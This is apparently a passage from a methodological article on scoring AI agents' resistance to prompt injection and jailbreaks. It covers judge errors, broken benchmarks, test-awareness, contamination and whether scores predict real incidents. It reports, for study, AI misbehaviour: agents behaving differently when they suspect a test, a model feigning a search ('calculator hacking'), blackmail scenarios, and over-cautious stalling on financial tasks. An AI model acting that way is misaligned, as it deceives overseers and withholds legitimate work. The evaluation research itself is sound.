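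A profile also shows what to fix, which can differ between two models with the same overall score. According to Snyk, the main remedy for direct attacks is a model with better safety training, and for indirect attacks it is limiting what the agent can reach. Snyk's default alerts go off when an individual goal scores 500 or more, rather than when the overall score is high, because risk on a single goal is specific enough to act on.

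The sensible compromise is to set a limit for each severe goal and use the composite score only to rank the models that meet every limit. A model that fails the limit for bank transfers is excluded, however well it does on everything else.

### What to publish with a composite

The minimum to publish with a score is the number of successes and tasks for each goal, the impact ratings, the cap and the grouping. With these, a buyer can recalculate the score for their own business, for example by removing goals their agent has no tools to carry out. Publishing the counts doesn't require publishing the attacks, so the usual worry about helping attackers is weaker.

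The score also needs an interval, because the formula magnifies sampling error. If attackers succeed in five of 50 independent tasks, the 95% interval for the ASR is 4.3% to 21.4%. For a goal with an impact of 9, the score is 250, but its interval runs from about 109, in Snyk's low range, to 534, in its high range. Hofer and colleagues don't yet give intervals, and F5 Labs reports its scores to two decimal places without intervals.

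To get an interval for the overall score, testers can draw a plausible success rate for each goal from a fitted statistical model such as the Beta-binomial, recalculate the score, and repeat this a few thousand times. To compare two AI models, they should calculate both scores in each repetition and report how often the first model is riskier. If both models faced the same tasks, the draws should account for this, because a task that is easy to attack in one model is often easy to attack in the other.

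Root mean squares also tend to overstate risk when samples are small, because squaring gives more weight to goals whose measured ASR is too high by chance than to goals whose measured ASR is too low. Suppose a model has a true ASR of 4% on each of many goals with an impact of 9, which gives a true score of 100. With 25 independent tasks per goal, the measured score will be about 140, and with 250 tasks about 105. A model can therefore look riskier than another because the testers ran fewer tasks on it.

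An interval describes only the uncertainty in the measurements, so the publisher also needs to test how much the ranking depends on the weights. This takes little effort because it requires no new attacks. The publisher recalculates the ranking with the cap at, for example, 10%, 20% and 60%, with each impact rating a point higher or lower, with a mean or maximum in place of the root mean square, and with all goals weighted equally regardless of category. F5, Catteddu, and Hofer and colleagues don't report how their rankings change under different weights, though Hofer and colleagues take a first step by showing the mean and maximum beside their roll-up for individual categories.

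If model A has a lower ASR than model B on every goal, no set of positive weights can make A look riskier, though a cap on the score can produce a tie. Where each model is better on some goals, the publisher should name the assumption that decides the order. For X and Y, it would be enough to say that Y is riskier if the score is capped at an ASR above 22.5%, and X is riskier if the cap is below that.

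## Checking that the tests measure resistance to attack

An agent can have a low attack success rate (ASR) without being resistant to attack. The judge may have missed successful attacks, the attack goals may have been impossible, or the agent may not have been capable enough to carry them out. Running more attempts or weighting the results differently fixes none of these problems. Testers can look for each of them to check the score's construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the property it is meant to measure.

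### Errors by the judge

It takes two numbers to describe how accurate a judge is. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Together they determine the ASR that testers should expect to measure:

expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

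Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores. Attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured ASR averages 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. It follows that the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the lower-scoring system, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the other. Knowing a judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether a comparison is fair.

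The problem also occurs in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, changing the judge reversed the order of two now-outdated models. A rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

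False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose the true ASR is 0.5%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. In 10,000 attempts, the judge correctly flags 45 of the 50 successful attacks and wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,950 failed ones. The measured ASR is 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the reported successes are false positives. An agent that resisted every attack would still have a measured ASR of 1.0%. If a developer halved the true rate to 0.25%, the measured rate would fall only from 1.4% to 1.2%.

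*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) audited two language-model judges by having people read the records of sampled attacks. The reviewers agreed with 94% of one judge's verdicts and 98% of the other's. In every disagreement, the judge had reported a success that never happened. Half of the sampled verdicts were successes, so about 12% of one judge's reported successes and 4% of the other's were false. Judges can also miss real successes. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a jailbreak that had an ASR of 0% on every model when the judge looked for fixed phrases, and up to 43% with a different judge.

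To correct for these errors, people label a sample of attempts on each agent, and the testers compare the labels with the judge's verdicts. They can then rearrange the formula:

true rate = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the low-rate example, this gives (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.5%. But the result is only as accurate as the FPR estimate. If people label 200 failed attacks and find two false alarms, the estimated FPR is 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.6%. With an FPR of 3.6%, the formula gives a negative true rate.

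When successes are rare, choosing the sample by verdict is more efficient. In the same example, people could read all 145 attempts that the judge called successes, confirm 45 of them, and then read 500 of the 9,855 that it called failures. If they find no missed successes in those 500, then probably less than 0.6% of the judged failures, or at most 59 attempts, were successes. The share of the 10,000 attempts that succeeded is then between 0.45% and 1.04%. Reading 2,000 judged failures and still finding none would lower the upper end to 0.6%. This range does not include the usual sampling error.

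*Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Enkrypt AI computes a risk score. A language model grades each response from 0 to 1, and people review those graded above 0.6. This review can remove false alarms, but it can't find successful attacks that the model graded too low. The company also compared the model's grades with human assessments for 200 responses per system. Agreement was lower for borderline cases, where reviewing only high scores is least useful. The formula also adds 10% to a finding's score once a person has validated it, so an agent's risk score depends partly on how many findings people check.

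### Harmless and broken tests

An attack goal should be harmful, possible to achieve, and out of reach unless the attack influences the agent. A high success rate without any attack is one warning sign that the goals may not meet these conditions. Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreaks, wrote 160 prompts meant to violate AI providers' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with up to 94% in some categories.

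When Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts, they found that many were harmless. One of the "adult content" prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They also compared the ten prompts about political activities with OpenAI's policy. Complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. Many of the ten ask whether the model can do something forbidden, without giving enough detail for it to do so. A model that answers "yes" then gets the same mark as one that produces targeted campaign material. The jailbreak study had reported an ASR above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but that figure is weak evidence of how readily those models break the policy.

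The remedy is to have experts check every goal against the definition of harm before testing. Gong and colleagues had three experts review 600 attack goals that had already passed the team's own validation. In this review, 92.0% of the goals for agent tasks and 86.7% of those for text-only tasks met the team's standard for harm. These are good results, but even an 8% share of harmless goals can distort a resistant agent's score. An agent that carried out every harmless instruction and refused every harmful one would have an attack success rate of 8%.

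Software faults can distort the rate much more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) examined three widely used sets of prompt injection tests. In one of them, Agent Security Bench, the test software added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent hadn't chosen them, and it counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the ASR fell from more than 70% to 9.25%.

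Some of AgentDojo's injections made the user's task impossible by replacing information that the agent needed, such as the items and amounts on a bill. One of its checks also marked a task as failed if the agent sent the right message plus an extra one. The original version therefore counted failures caused by the test against the agent. After repairs, GPT-4o completed 72.19% of users' tasks under attack, up from 60.87%.

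Bhagwatkar and colleagues were promoting their own defence, but they released corrected versions of both test sets, so other teams can check these faults. The researchers recommend against using Agent Security Bench or InjecAgent, the third set, in future evaluations.

Repairs can introduce new faults, so testers need to check the changed tasks too. A common check is to replay a known solution and see if it still works. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) shows that this check is unreliable. In 16 cases, the researchers disabled the main route to the solution but left another one open. The replay failed every time, although an agent could still have completed the task. Searching for any working route correctly shows whether a task can still be completed.

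### Weakness that looks like resistance

An agent that often fails at ordinary tasks, such as booking a flight, may fail at harmful ones for the same reason. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models they compared, the small and now outdated Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, at 0.89 out of 1. On InjecAgent, which tests resistance to injected instructions, it scored 0.32, close to the bottom. Its high AgentHarm score may only reflect incompetence at the harmful tasks, but the gap between the two scores doesn't prove this because the tests measure different behaviour.

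*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports the opposite case, in tests of coding agents that control physical equipment. No agent refused a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded run, yet their attack success rates ranged from 72.22% to 94.29%. Much of that variation probably reflects differences in the agents' ability to complete the tasks.

An agent that can't complete a bank transfer won't complete a fraudulent one, so its low ASR is a fair estimate of its current risk. It is reasonable to argue that such weakness should count as safety, but the protection disappears when the developer improves the agent, and until then the agent is bad at its job. A buyer therefore needs to know how much of a low ASR comes from weakness.

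*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates safety from inability in tests of agents that operate phones. It classes each result as a safe action, an unsafe action or a failure to do anything useful. Avoiding such failures correlated at 0.906 with general skill at using a phone, which is strong evidence that the failures mostly reflect a lack of ability. Gemini, Claude and Seed models still failed in this way in 37% to 44% of cases. When they did act, 82% to 89% of their actions were safe. At values near the middle of these ranges, 100 cases might include 40 failures to act, 51 safe actions and nine unsafe ones. Reporting only the 9% unsafe rate would make it look as if the agent had handled the other 91 cases safely.

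Caution about ordinary work can have the same effect. In experiments for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded with the default instructions, but the records showed that the model often put off financial actions because it lacked some details. The researchers then told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification, which made it less likely to hold back. The default instructions are the right ones to test if customers will use them, but the changed instructions show more clearly whether the model resists the attack itself.

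An agent may also ignore an injection because the injection is irrelevant to its current task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its resistance measure doesn't separate such cases from deliberate refusals. The difference matters because an attacker can write an injection that fits the task better, as Gong and colleagues did.

The simplest remedy is to report how much legitimate work the agent completes, both with and without attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did this for several defences on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks to which they added data theft attacks. The agent used GPT-4o:

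| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.73% | 47.40% | 56.09% |
| Injection detector | 6.90% | 5.65% | 0% |
| Sanitizer | 59.09% | 63.91% | 0% |

The sanitizer is the researchers' own defence. It uses a language model to rewrite each tool's output and remove suspicious instructions. The sanitizer is no better than the detector on ASR alone, but the other two columns show that the detector achieved its perfect result by making the agent almost useless.

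Task completion needs a separate check because some tasks may be scored as complete even if the agent does nothing. An idle agent would then get credit for both completing the task and perfectly resisting attacks. Testers can find these tasks by running an agent that takes no action, as *What Counts as the Same Task?* did.

Testers should also find out whether the agent can carry out the attacker's action when the user properly asks for it. AgentDojo includes this check, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It gives the agent each attack goal as an ordinary user task. An invented example shows what the check adds:

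| | ASR | Completes the action when the user asks | ASR as a share of what it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| Agent B | 12% | 96% | 12.5% |

Agent A has the lower ASR, but relative to its ability it gives in more than twice as often. An upgrade that raised its ability to agent B's level could make it the more dangerous agent. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the goals an agent can achieve may not be the ones on which it gives in. If an agent would refuse an action even when the user asked for it, testers can measure its ability with a harmless task that has the same steps, such as sending a file to the user's own server.

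Testers can also leave out runs in which the agent's lack of capability decided the result. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) excludes runs in which the agent wasn't capable enough to reach the injection. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also reports an ASR for only the runs in which the agent completed the user's task. But an ASR for only completed tasks leaves out runs in which the agent resisted an attack by noticing it and stopping work, so testers should publish the ASR over all runs as well.

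### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The ASR will be too low if the agent becomes more careful, and too high if it infers that nothing is at stake and follows instructions more freely.

Testers can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, and compare the ASR in runs with and without such remarks. The ASR may be lower in runs with these remarks even if the suspicion had no effect, because crude attacks are more likely both to make the model suspicious and to fail. The model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

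A controlled experiment is more informative. Testers run the same attacks in two versions of the environment, one with obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names and an almost empty mailbox, and one without them. If the attack success rate (ASR) differs, the signs affect behaviour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between ASRs of 10% and 15%, testers need about 680 independent attempts in each version.

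One objection is that recognising the situation may not change what an agent does. The closest evidence comes from *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave eight models security assessment tasks involving sensitive public services. They then showed each model its own record up to the first page it had retrieved, and asked whether the site was real or a test. In the hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the site as real 95% of the time but never refused. Most of the other models also usually recognised the real sites and carried on.

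However, the same study shows that apparent surroundings can strongly affect behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex did well on simple exercises using dummy sites when the addresses were obviously local, but refused every exercise when the same sites appeared under the addresses of real organisations. Yet Sonnet 4.5 refused none of the more realistic tasks, which had different instructions. Recognition seems to affect behaviour only in some settings, and the wording of the request may matter more.

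These results concern direct requests, so they don't show how a model responds to an injection when it suspects a test. The models also gave their opinion of the site only when asked, so they may not have considered the question while working. Their explanations of their own behaviour were unreliable too. In the hardest tasks, 69% of the explanations cited a defensive purpose that wasn't in the request. Testers should give more weight to a change in the attack success rate (ASR) than to a model's stated reasons.

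Jones and colleagues also noticed that Gemini models kept looking for a hidden piece of text after they had found the weakness, even on sites that were supposed to be real. The models seem to have learned this from practice exercises, where finding such text proves that the player has succeeded.

### Training on published attacks

Developers can train a model on published attacks, either deliberately or because the attacks are in text collected from the web. The model then does better on tests that use those attacks without necessarily becoming more resistant to other attacks.

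Training of this kind can be legitimate, because criminals also use published attacks and a model that resists them is safer. But the improvement may not extend to attacks the model hasn't seen.

A low attack success rate (ASR) is weaker evidence of resistance when the attacks all look alike. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all five sets of prompt injection tests it surveyed used ready-made templates that didn't adapt to the task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to find and remove injections. It let through 8.0% of AgentDojo's existing attacks on workplace chat tasks. When the researchers tried seven new templates that disguised the injection as harmless data, the ASR rose to 72.0%. Some of the increase comes from the additional tries, but the low initial rate clearly depended on the form of the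 attacks.

One way to rule out contamination is to compare dates. Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that their sanitizer couldn't have learned the answers to AgentDojo, because the test set was released in June 2024 and GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The sanitizer also worked when they replaced GPT-4o with other models whose training data ended before June 2024. This check was sensible at the time, but it can't rule out contamination in models trained on more recent data.

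For newer models, testers need attacks that they have never published. They can then compare four success rates, as in this invented example:

| | ASR with published attacks | ASR with unpublished attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Older agent, trained before publication | 40% | 40% |
| New agent | 1% | 12% |

The older agent's results show that the two sets of attacks are about equally strong, so the gap between 1% and 12% for the new agent suggests that it learned to resist the published attacks in particular. Its ASR with unpublished attacks is still lower than the older agent's, at 12% instead of 40%, but this improvement is much smaller than the published test suggests. Without the older agent, the testers couldn't tell whether the unpublished attacks were simply stronger. They also have to replace the unpublished attacks eventually, because when they test a model through its developer's online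 service, the developer may keep a record of the attacks.

### Repeatability

A score is of little use if it changes every time someone runs the test. Test-retest agreement measures how closely the results of two complete runs on the same agents match. It reflects variation from the agent, the attacker and the judge together. Testers should report the typical change in the score as well as the correlation between runs. If every agent's score rises by 50 points, the correlation is still perfect, but an agent that was under a fixed limit in the first run may be over it in the second. If the agent runs on a provider's servers, a change in its score may also mean that the provider updated the agent between runs.

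Many published comparisons omit this check. Wang and colleagues ran each model once on each test and acknowledge that their intervals leave out variation between runs.

Split-half agreement needs only one run and shows whether the ranking of agents depends on which attack goals happened to be in the test. Testers divide the goals into two random halves, score every agent on each half and calculate the correlation, r, between the two sets of scores. Because each half has only half the goals, r understates the reliability of the full test. The standard correction, 2r/(1 + r), turns a correlation of 0.6 into 0.75. One of the tests that Wang and colleagues used measures whether models resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, and its two halves agreed only moderately, at 0.70. Both halves come from the same run, so this check can't detect changes between runs, such as a provider's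 update.

Correlations are also unreliable when they are based on too few agents. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between the results of two safety tests, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly picked seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the samples gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

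Agreement between judges shows whether different people or models apply the success criterion in the same way. The plain percentage can mislead when successes are rare. Suppose two judges each find ten successes in 1,000 attempts, but never the same ones. They agree on 98% of the attempts, yet they don't agree on a single success. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

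kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For these two judges, chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is about −0.01.

In an audit for *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), two people independently judged 100 attacks and agreed on 97. One counted 32 successes and the other 33, so they would have agreed on 56% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93. They also judged whether the automatic success criteria for the 100 cases were correct and again agreed on 97. Kappa was lower, at 0.84, because they considered most of the criteria correct and so would have agreed more often by chance. Gong and colleagues compared a language-model judge with the majority verdict of three experts and got a kappa of 0.78 to 0.85, depending on the type of attack.

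Two judges can still make the same mistake, particularly if they are similar models or follow the same instructions. Good agreement also doesn't show that the criterion was sensible. Two people could agree perfectly on whether a model had answered the question about dating apps, even if that was a poor criterion.

A perfectly repeatable score can also be worthless. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690 in every run on the test's main measure, F1, beating five of the 21 real models. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and it gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. Averaging the accuracy on safe records with the accuracy on unsafe records would give the program 0.5, the same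 as guessing.

Testers can check whether a score reflects the property it is named for by comparing it with a different test of that property. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to three jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. Both tests are meant to measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and the correlation is some evidence that AgentHarm does, even though it counts failed attempts as safe. However, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests also used OpenAI models as judges, so shared judging errors could account for part of the correlation.

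## Testing whether the score predicts real incidents

A score can pass all of these checks and still be a poor predictor of what happens when organisations use the agent. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts outcomes outside the test, such as attackers stealing data by planting instructions in an agent's mail. As of early October 2026, no published study seems to have compared agents' attack-test scores with later incidents, so nobody can yet say whether an agent that scores 83 on Snyk's scale will have fewer incidents than one that scores 316.

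The main obstacle to testing whether a score predicts real incidents is a lack of suitable data. Researchers already know how to run this kind of study, because they have run similar ones on companies' security ratings and on software vulnerabilities.

### How to run the study

1. The researchers freeze the score. They record the agent versions, attacks, judge and weights, and publish every score with a date before the follow-up starts. Anyone who can adjust the weights after seeing the incidents can make almost any score look predictive.
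2. They define an incident. One workable definition is a confirmed case in which text from an outsider led the agent to disclose data, move money or change files without permission. The people who decide whether a case qualifies shouldn't know the agent's score, because they may look harder for trouble where the score was bad.
3. They choose a measure of exposure, such as the number of outside documents the agent reads. If agent A reads a million outside emails in a year and has 20 incidents, while agent B reads 100,000 and has four, B has fewer incidents but twice the rate per email.
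4. They follow a fixed list of deployments for a fixed period, perhaps a year, including the ones where nothing goes wrong. A collection of news reports can't replace this, because it leaves out the quiet deployments and so gives no rate.
5. They compare the scores with the outcomes, and also with a simple alternative forecast, such as last year's incident rate. If the alternative does just as well, the attack tests have added nothing to the forecast.

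### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is how well the score separates deployments that go on to have incidents from those that don't. Suppose two deployments had incidents, and their agents had risk scores of 400 and 150. Three others had none, and their agents had risk scores of 300, 100 and 50. There are six ways to pair a deployment that had an incident with one that didn't, and in five of them the one with the incident had the higher score. The discrimination is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

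Calibration is how closely the forecast rates match the observed ones. Suppose someone forecasts a yearly risk of 1% for 1,000 deployments and 4% for another 1,000. About 10 deployments in the first group and 40 in the second should then have incidents within a year. If 20 and 80 do, the ranking is just as good, but the forecasts are half of what they should be. That might not matter to a buyer choosing between two agents, but an insurer that set its premiums by those forecasts would lose a lot of money.

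Most risk scores can't be checked for calibration as they stand, because a score of 83 out of 1,000 isn't a probability. Researchers would have to use one year's data to estimate the incident rate for each score, then test those estimates on the next year's data.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if there was an incident and 0 if there wasn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if there is no incident and 0.81 if there is one. When incidents are rare, even an uninformative forecast can score well. If 1% of deployments have incidents, someone who forecasts 1% for all of them scores 0.0099 without distinguishing any deployment from any other. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret unless it is compared with the score from forecasting the average incident rate for every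 deployment.

### How many deployments it takes

Suppose researchers divide deployments into a group with good scores and a group with bad ones, and want to know if their yearly incident rates differ. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. For 1% and 2%, this is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300.

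| True yearly incident rates | Deployments needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

With incident rates of 1% and 2%, the study would record about 23 incidents in one group and 46 in the other. It needs many more deployments than that because most would have no incident.

These numbers assume that deployments are independent, which is optimistic. If 2,300 companies run the same agent, a single new attack could hit many of them in the same week. Suppose each group contains ten agents with 230 deployments each, and the correlation between deployments of the same agent is only 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 229 × 0.01 = 3.29, so the 2,300 deployments in each group provide as much information as about 700 independent ones.

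Testing the score requires dozens of different agents with a wide spread of scores. A study of two agents, however many customers they have, can show that one had more incidents but not that the score explains the difference, because the two also differ in price, age and type of customer.

### Why the results could mislead

Victims don't notice or report every incident. If they report half of the incidents for every agent, the ranking stays the same, but the study needs about twice as many deployments (the third row of the table) and its calibration will be off by a factor of two. Unequal reporting can reverse the ranking. Suppose agent A has a true incident rate of 1% and its logs reveal 80% of incidents, while agent B has a true rate of 2% and its logs reveal 30%. The recorded rates are 0.8% and 0.6%, so the safer agent looks more dangerous. Researchers can estimate the share of incidents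 that goes unnoticed by auditing a random sample of logs from both agents.

Exposure also varies in ways that a count of documents doesn't capture. A bank might choose the best-scoring agent because criminals target banks, and still have more incidents than a florist with a worse agent.

The hardest problem is that people act on scores. Suppose one agent's score implies a 4% yearly risk of an incident and another's implies 2%. The first agent's operators respond by requiring human approval for every payment, which lowers the rate to 1%. The second agent's operators change nothing, and incidents occur at the expected rate. The data would then suggest that the score ranks the agents in the wrong order, even though the first agent's operators prevented most of its incidents because they acted on the score.

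Withholding the scores from operators would prevent them from adding safeguards in response, but few people would agree to keep a safety warning from a company that needs it. Recording every safeguard and comparing only deployments with similar ones is more acceptable, although it leaves fewer deployments in each comparison. Researchers could also score archived versions of agents whose incidents are already on record, since operators couldn't have reacted to scores that didn't exist yet. The researchers would have to choose the attacks and weights without looking at the incidents, and the developer would have to keep the old versions available.

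### Forecasting a large test from a small one

The closest research deals with parts of the problem, such as the difference in scale between testing and use. A developer might test a thousand attacks, while users send billions of requests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how the risk from the worst request grows with the number of requests. They started with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour on one try. Many requests that seem to fail have a small chance of success that shows up only with repeated tries.

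Their method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each request in a small test set, and convert it to −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest values and plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are, so that the riskiest of 1,000 requests counts as a one-in-1,000 event. Statistical theory suggests that these extreme values should lie roughly on a straight line.
3. Extend the line to estimate the elicitation probability of a one-in-100,000 request that the test set was too small to contain.

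The researchers tried this with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all their combinations of test size and deployment size, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here, and a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest, produced them 72% of the time.

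A tenfold margin of error is large, but the forecast may still distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. The larger limitation is that the "deployment" was a second batch of requests from the same generator, so the study shows that a small test can forecast the results of a larger test of the same kind. Jones, Tong and colleagues did not include attackers who adapt or changes in what people ask for, which are probably the main sources of error for agents. Another limitation is that the models were from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations.

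Estimates of the individual probabilities may improve. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method that searches a model's internal activations for rare behaviour and suggests using its results as inputs to forecasts like these. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a buyer of a commercial agent doesn't have.

### Checking forecasts against real traffic

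Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI came much closer to a validation study in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. To forecast how a new model would behave, they took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. After the release, the same grader assessed the new model's real conversations.

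For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. An attack test resembles these prompts more than it resembles the simulation, because both use inputs chosen to cause failures. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

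Three of the six misses came from prompts about extremism. No model had failed any of these prompts, so the test results were tied at zero while the real rates rose and fell by factors of 2.5 to 18. Two versions of an agent that both withstood every attack in a fixed set would also tie at zero, even if their real failure rates differed.

This is some of the best available evidence that a test built from hard cases can poorly predict how often failures occur in ordinary use. It isn't direct evidence against attack-test scores, because the conversations behind these forecasts came from ordinary ChatGPT users rather than business customers or coding agents, and the outcomes were bad replies rather than successful attacks.

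For GPT-5.4, the latest of the three releases, the simulation was no better on average than a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it was closer in 11 of 20 categories. Its largest error was for what Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Agents depend far more on their environment than chatbots do, so this problem is likely to be bigger for them.

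Even the good results call for caution because the same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. A mistake they make consistently won't show up as a forecasting error.

The paper is also a useful example of registering predictions before seeing the outcomes. The team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The improved simulation beat the challenging prompts in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the comparison methods, which reduced the result to six of nine (p = 0.047). They publish all three sets of results, so readers can see how much depended on the corrections, and they warn against treating the last set as confirmation.

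Outsiders can try something similar with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Neither source works for very rare behaviour. In a companion post, OpenAI calculates that a behaviour must occur in at least about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000.

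### From red-team hours to yearly harm

Another approach is to calculate real-world risk from the test results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could do this for an AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. This one covers novices who want the assistant's help to cause large-scale harm, such as by making a dangerous pathogen.

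The developer hires people, called a red team, to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a list of harmful requests. The developer records how long each member takes and adds time for the accounts that the safeguards would have banned. Experts then estimate how many people attempt this kind of harm each year, how long they are willing to spend on it, how their chance of success grows with the time they spend, and how much damage a success would do.

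The calculation treats the safeguards as a delay. A novice who makes Q requests per day to an unprotected assistant needs r/Q days to make r requests. With the safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time estimated from the red team's results.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. Each year 100 people try to cause harm, each success causes $1 million of damage, and anyone who gets answers to 40 requests succeeds. At two requests a day, this takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant, and 40 of the 100 people are willing to spend that long, so the expected damage is $40 million. The red team needed 30 extra days to get past the safeguards, and only ten people would spend 50 days, so the damage falls to $10 million. Five people would have succeeded without any AI, causing $5 million of damage, so the assistant adds $5 million a year with the safeguards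 and $35 million without them.

The result is in units that a board or a regulator can use, unlike an attack success rate, but it depends heavily on guesses. If 20 people would spend 50 days instead of ten, the added damage triples to $15 million, even though the red team's results are the same. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of overstating risk. The model assumes that attempts are independent, which fails if somebody publishes a method that gets past the safeguards every time. They treat that case separately, and in their example simulation the risk takes three months to exceed the limit after such a method appears, so a developer that reacts within one month is in time.

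This reasoning is hard to apply to attacks on agents. It works because the harm takes weeks of effort, so a delay discourages people and gives the developer time to react. Clymer and colleagues say that a case like theirs is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm. A planted instruction that makes an agent send out a password can cause harm in seconds. Preparing the attack still takes time, which a developer could measure, but attacking each additional victim then takes almost no effort.

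### Two fields that did check their scores

Bitsight and similar companies rate the security of other companies by what is visible from outside, such as how quickly they fix known flaws. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022) compared these ratings with cyberattacks that the insurance broker's clients had reported to their insurers. For each year from 2018 to 2021, it compared the rating at the beginning of the year with the incidents during that year. The data covered 12,000 organisations and almost 16,000 company-years, with an incident rate of 2.35%, or roughly 370 incidents.

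| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident compared with the top band |
|---|---|
| Above 750 | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

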